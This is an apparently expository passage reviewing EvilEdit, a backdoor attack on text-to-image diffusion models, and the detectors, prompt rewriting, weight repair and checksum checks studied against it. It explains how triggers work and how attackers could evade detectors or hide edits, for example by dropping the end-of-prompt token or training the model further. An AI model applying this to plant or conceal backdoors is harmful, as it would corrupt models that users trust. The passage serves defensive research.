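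The way each attack is prepared for varied prompts may also matter. Chew and colleagues point out that the original tests of Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion used captions from standard datasets, while those of EvilEdit and the Textual Inversion attack used short templates. EvilEdit and the Textual Inversion attack lost the most effectiveness on long prompts.

However, the long-prompt test lacks an important control. EvilEdit can at best make "beautiful cat" act like "zebra", so the fair comparison is how often the clean model draws a zebra when "zebra" is added to the end of a caption about a person on a bed. Chew and colleagues do not report this. If the clean model usually ignores the extra word, we can learn little about the backdoor from a 2% success rate.

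In their tests of the Textual Inversion attack, whose trigger also names an object and stands in the same place, the target appeared in 30% to 42% of the images. An added object can therefore show up in the picture, so the position alone is less likely to have caused EvilEdit's near-total failure. The two attacks have different targets, though, and a zebra may be harder to fit into an everyday scene.

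Zhai (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, tested EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the trigger placed more naturally. The test took COCO captions that already contained "cat" and replaced the word with "beautiful cat", so the trigger fit the scene. EvilEdit was still less effective on these captions than in its original setting. Zhai wanted working backdoor examples to test a detector, so he kept only the prompts that succeeded and gave no success rate. The result supports the view that real captions weaken EvilEdit, but it doesn't show by how much.

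For an attacker, it matters more that the backdoor works when the trigger is in its natural position than when it is at the end of an unrelated caption. Someone who wants a picture of a stop sign will usually make it the subject of the prompt, and often put it first. The original results are most relevant to such prompts and are a poor guide to prompts that mention the trigger late or as a minor detail.

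### Newer image generators

All these tests used versions of Stable Diffusion whose denoising network is a U-Net. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a transformer instead, and nobody appears to have published a test of EvilEdit on one. Zhai wrote in 2025 that all existing backdoor attacks on text-to-image models were designed for U-Nets. To test a detector on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Zhai used Rickrolling the Artist, which changes the text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) covers backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3, but it also plants them in the model's text encoders.

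An attacker would have to adapt EvilEdit to use it on Stable Diffusion 3, although Wang and colleagues write that it can work on any text-to-image diffusion model because it edits the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers. Its text and image vectors pass through the same attention layers and influence one another, so the vector for a word changes from layer to layer and from one denoising step to the next. EvilEdit's formula needs one fixed vector for the trigger and one for the target. The attacker could, for example, average each word's vectors over many pictures and steps, but the edit might then no longer be data-free.

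## Can the backdoor be detected or removed?

Because a backdoor stays hidden until a prompt contains the trigger, most proposed defences inspect each prompt as the model processes it. Others reword the prompt, try to repair the weights, or check the model file before anyone uses it.

### Detecting triggered prompts

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first method for detecting triggered prompts in text-to-image models. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who developed EvilEdit.) The method uses each word's attention map. These maps normally mark different parts of the picture, but in the backdoor attacks Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion, the trigger made the maps of all the words in the prompt look alike, which the group calls assimilation. They explain that the trigger must suppress the other words to produce the attacker's picture.

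T2IShield has two ways to measure this. The simpler version averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps, which gives maps M₁ to M_L for a prompt of L tokens, and computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖,

where M̄ is the average of all the maps. A small F means that the maps are similar, and T2IShield flags any prompt with an F below 2.5. The other version calculates the covariance of the maps and passes it to a trained classifier. On the two attacks, the threshold reached an average F1 score of 86.5% and the classifier 88.9%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags.

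Wang and colleagues did not test T2IShield on EvilEdit, which leaves it a weaker signal to detect. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that tested EvilEdit's dog-to-cat swap, includes attention maps for several attacks. Assimilation was clear in VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture with a fixed image, but with EvilEdit each word still had its own distinct map. Lin and colleagues suggest that replacing a single object has little influence on the rest of the prompt. This fits EvilEdit's formula. In "a beautiful cat under a tree", the edit gives the cat a zebra's keys and values, but the picture still contains a tree for the word "tree" to mark. Lin and colleagues add that a mismatch between a word and its map, such as "dog" marking a cat, might be a better sign of this kind of backdoor.

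UFID, a later detector, generates 15 variations of the prompt and compares the resulting pictures. If the pictures are all very similar, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the prompt. UFID needs no access to the weights, but it works best on attacks that replace the whole picture.

Zhai tested the detector NaviT2I on EvilEdit using captions about cats. NaviT2I measures how much each word changes neuron activity in the model, and an unusually large change suggests a trigger.

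To find a backdoor, STEDF searches for changes concentrated in particular weights and for effects that are uneven across the denoising steps.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, which learns what normal image generation looks like. NDDL summarises each denoising step as numbers that describe the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise. A small network trained only on ordinary prompts predicts the numbers for the next step, and NDDL flags a prompt if the predictions are too far off over a short run of steps.

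Li and colleagues justify this with a simple bound. Suppose the network's prediction is never off by more than η, and the trigger shifts a step by δ from its normal course. The error on the triggered prompt is then at least δ − η, so if δ is more than twice η, it must exceed the error on any ordinary prompt. But the bound assumes the network predicts equally well from the unusual states that a backdoor creates, which never appeared in its training.

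*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAA, a newer detector from the group behind T2IShield. DAA tracks the attention map of the token that marks the end of the prompt. In the first few denoising steps, this map usually changes faster than the average map, but with a triggered prompt it changes more slowly. DAA needs only five or six steps and takes about 0.4 seconds per prompt on a consumer graphics card, compared with 3 seconds for T2IShield and 47 for UFID.

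The table gives both papers' results on EvilEdit. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. T2IShield and DAA have two figures in the 2025 columns because each has two versions.

| Detector | Accuracy, 2026 test (%) | AUC, 2026 test (%) | AUC, 2025 test (%) | F1, 2025 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
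| UFID | 62.5 | 62.2 | 53.1 | 19.7 |
| T2IShield | 85.3 | 85.8 | 57.1 / 64.5 | 7.8 / 1.7 |
| NaviT2I | 94.8 | 95.5 | – | – |
| STEDF | 98.0 | 98.1 | – | – |
| NDDL | 98.5 | 98.6 | – | – |
| DAA | – | – | 78.1 / 80.2 | 75.3 / 74.8 |

The two tests' results differ most for T2IShield. Its F1 scores in the 2025 test mean that it caught fewer than one in ten triggered prompts. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the AUC was also close to that of random guessing. Chew and colleagues also call T2IShield ineffective against EvilEdit, arguing that assimilation doesn't occur in this attack. An accuracy of 85.3% is hard to reconcile with either finding.

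The choice of ordinary prompts may explain part of the gap. In the 2025 test, each ordinary prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger words removed, so the two sets described the same scenes. Li and colleagues took 1,000 of each from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users, and don't say whether they matched the two sets. If the sets differed in subject or length, a detector could have told them apart without detecting the backdoor. The tests also used different triggers, and Li and colleagues used only "beautiful cat".

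DAA did better than T2IShield in the 2025 test, but its F1 score was only about 75%. With equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, a detector that flagged everything would score 67%.

### What counts as a successful detection?

The two papers also differ in which prompts a detector is supposed to flag. For the 2025 test, the researchers checked each picture with CLIP and BLIP and, like Zhai, dropped any triggered prompt that had not produced the target. Li and colleagues describe no such check, so their test apparently counts flagging any prompt that contains "beautiful cat" as correct, whether or not the model draws a zebra.

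This could affect many of the prompts, since EvilEdit almost never worked when Chew and colleagues added the trigger to the end of a long caption. Flagging a failed attack can still be useful, because it warns the user that the model has a backdoor. It is also possible, since the edit changes the trigger's keys and values even when no zebra appears. But the detector might be reacting to the phrase itself. Running the same prompts through the clean model would settle this, because a detector that flags "beautiful cat" there too has not found a backdoor. Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

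Even with 98.5% accuracy, NDDL would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and that NDDL misclassifies 1.5% of prompts both with and without it. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 1,500, so only about one flag in 16 would be correct. A word that keeps recurring in the flagged prompts could still help the user identify the trigger. To help find it, NDDL replaces each word in turn with a neutral one such as "the" and checks whether the prompt then looks normal.

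An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to avoid it. Wang and colleagues tested this against DAA by leaving the end-of-prompt token out of EvilEdit's formula. The change weakened the attack more than the detector. The attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 56%, while the AUC of DAA's better version fell only from 86.0% to 82.8%. But this was a simple attempt, and newer attacks build in measures to avoid detectors.

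The same experiment also measured how much EvilEdit damages ordinary pictures. On COCO captions, the clean model's FID was 19.07 and the edited model's was 18.82. This agrees with the very small change reported in the original EvilEdit paper, not with the large one that Guo and colleagues reported in *REDEditing*.

### Rewriting the prompt

Rewording every prompt might stop a backdoor that needs a particular phrase, even if the defender doesn't know the phrase. Synonyms may not be different enough, because EvilEdit's change also affects words similar to the trigger. Chew and colleagues therefore designed PEPPER to have GPT-4.1, a language model, rewrite the prompt using words that have a different meaning but should still produce a similar picture. GPT-4.1 also adds a few minor details. For example, PEPPER turned "a photo of beautiful car" into a description of a "stunning metallic chariot"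 on a city street.

The PEPPER paper compares its defence with others on short prompts. Textual perturbation, an earlier method from the same group, combines synonyms, translation and small spelling changes. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the user.

| Defence | "beautiful cat": CLIP / GPT-4o (%) | "mb pen": CLIP / GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
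| Synonym replacement | – | 100 / 100 |
| Paraphrasing | – | 100 / 99 |
| Textual perturbation | – | 63 / 32 |
| PEPPER | 32 / 21 | 1 / 0 |
| T2IShield | 27 / 9 | 51 / 15 |
| UFID | 99 / 11 | 97 / 8 |

PEPPER almost eliminated the "mb pen" backdoor, while synonym replacement had no effect even at its strongest setting. Chew and colleagues attribute the failure to synonyms staying too close in meaning to the trigger. Synonym replacement may also have failed because "mb" isn't a word, so it has no synonyms and stays in the prompt. PEPPER can drop such strings. In one published example, it removed the meaningless trigger "[V]" from a prompt about a bathroom sink.

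PEPPER did much worse with "beautiful cat": the zebra still appeared in a fifth to a third of the pictures. The rewritten prompt has to describe a beautiful cat, and a phrase like "elegant feline" may be close enough to set off the backdoor. This weakness is serious because ordinary phrases are the more dangerous triggers.

Rewriting prompts also changes the images. With PEPPER, the FID on short prompts rose from 12.05 to 37.95 for the "mb pen" model and from 21.60 to 50.38 for the "beautiful cat" model. Chew and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in style and composition, since short prompts leave many details unspecified. Textual perturbation did worse, with an FID of 85.11 for "mb pen", probably because a spelling change can turn "pen" into "pan".

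On long prompts, EvilEdit's attack success rates were between 1% and 5% with PEPPER and between 0% and 5% without any defence, so this test can't show whether PEPPER helps. The only evidence that it works against EvilEdit comes from the short prompts.

With UFID as the defence, the attack's success rate for "beautiful cat" was 99% when scored with CLIP but 11% when scored with GPT-4o. Without a defence, it was 100% with both. UFID only blocks prompts and doesn't alter the pictures, so it isn't clear why the two scores differ when it is used.

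Chew and colleagues checked the scorers against three human judges on 200 pictures. CLIP agreed with the majority of judges on 99% of the pictures and GPT-4o on 98.5%. But all the pictures came from PEPPER's long-prompt test, in which the target seldom appeared, so a scorer that always answered "no target" would have agreed with the judges on roughly nine pictures in ten. The check therefore provides little evidence about the short-prompt results, where the disagreement occurred.

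### Repairing the model

T2IShield also tries to find the trigger and remove its effect. It cuts a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture resembles the original. It repeats this until one token remains. If neither half produces a similar picture, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. This should work when the trigger is a single strange character, but not when it is "beautiful cat". Once the search separates the two words, neither should produce a zebra, because EvilEdit's protected whitelist is meant to prevent that, so T2IShield would wrongly clear the prompt.

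Once T2IShield has a trigger, it edits the model to treat the trigger like an empty prompt, using the same kind of concept editing that inspired EvilEdit. Wang and colleagues tried two editing methods on 16 triggers from Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%, and the repaired model's pictures closely resembled normal ones. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, reduced the rate to 20%, but the pictures were no more like normal ones than before the repair.

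Most of these triggers were meaningless strings or odd characters, so users lose nothing if the model ignores them. But erasing "beautiful cat" would remove a phrase that people want to use. Chew and colleagues noticed this kind of damage in T2IShield's repaired pictures. For example, one prompt about people skiing no longer produced any people.

Their own figures for EvilEdit show that T2IShield worked better than the word "ineffective" suggests. It reduced the attack's success rate for "beautiful cat" from 100% to 27% according to CLIP and 9% according to GPT-4o, slightly better than PEPPER, while the FID rose only from 21.60 to 22.19. For "mb pen", T2IShield did worse than PEPPER and the FID rose from 12.05 to 60.87, so some of the apparent protection may have come from damaging the images.

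In the EvilEdit paper, most of the backdoor's effect survived further training, which is another possible way to remove it. Wang and colleagues retrained all the weights of a backdoored model on captioned pictures of Pokémon. The exact result is unclear because the introduction gives a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps, but the section on the experiment gives 80%, and its graph runs to 15,000 steps. One of the step counts may be a misprint.

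Retraining on Pokémon captions is also a fairly easy test for the backdoor to pass, because it probably does little to change what the model draws for "beautiful cat". Retraining on ordinary photographs of cats, with captions that include the trigger, would be a harder test, but a user who doesn't know the trigger could only include it by luck.

Erasing the target instead of the trigger is also unreliable. Braun, Grebe and colleagues found that some backdoors survive concept erasure, which is editing or retraining meant to stop a model from drawing something.

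The simplest repair is to replace the key and value matrices with those from a clean copy of the same model, such as the official release. This would remove EvilEdit's backdoor completely, but if the attacker started from a customised model, it would also undo any customisation stored in those matrices. It wouldn't help against an attack such as TWIST, which changes the text encoder.

### Checking where the file came from

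A user who can get a clean copy of the model may not need a detector, because they can compare the two files' checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a whole file. Changing even one weight changes the code, so the checksum of a file edited with EvilEdit can't match the official one. Hugging Face displays a checksum for each large file, which makes the comparison easy. Its scans for malicious code won't detect the edit, because EvilEdit adds no code to the file.

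The user has to get the official checksum from the right place. Someone who mistakes "runwaym1" for "runwayml" will probably read the checksum on the attacker's page, where it will match the doctored file. A digital signature addresses this problem by tying the file to the publisher's identity. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models. Signing only helps if the publisher does it and the user checks whose signature it is.

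The official copy can also disappear. Runway removed its models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face in August 2024, so people who wanted that model had to rely on copies under other accounts. They could still compare a copy's checksum with one recorded earlier.

A checksum is much less useful for customised models, because every honest modification also changes it, even a change in the number format. Comparing the weights would give more information. EvilEdit's formula implies that the difference between an edited matrix and the clean one has a rank of at most 77, one for each token in the padded prompt, while other changes to these matrices could have a rank of several hundred. A low-rank change confined to the key and value matrices would therefore be suspicious, although honest edits with TIME or UCE would look similar. An attacker could also hide the pattern by training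 the model a little more after the edit.

Checking a model against the publisher's official release doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. The official file would contain it, the checksum would match and the signature would be genuine. Comparison also fails if a company adds a backdoor to a model it trains for a customer, because the customer has no clean version to compare it with. In both cases, the user has to rely on testing the model's behaviour.
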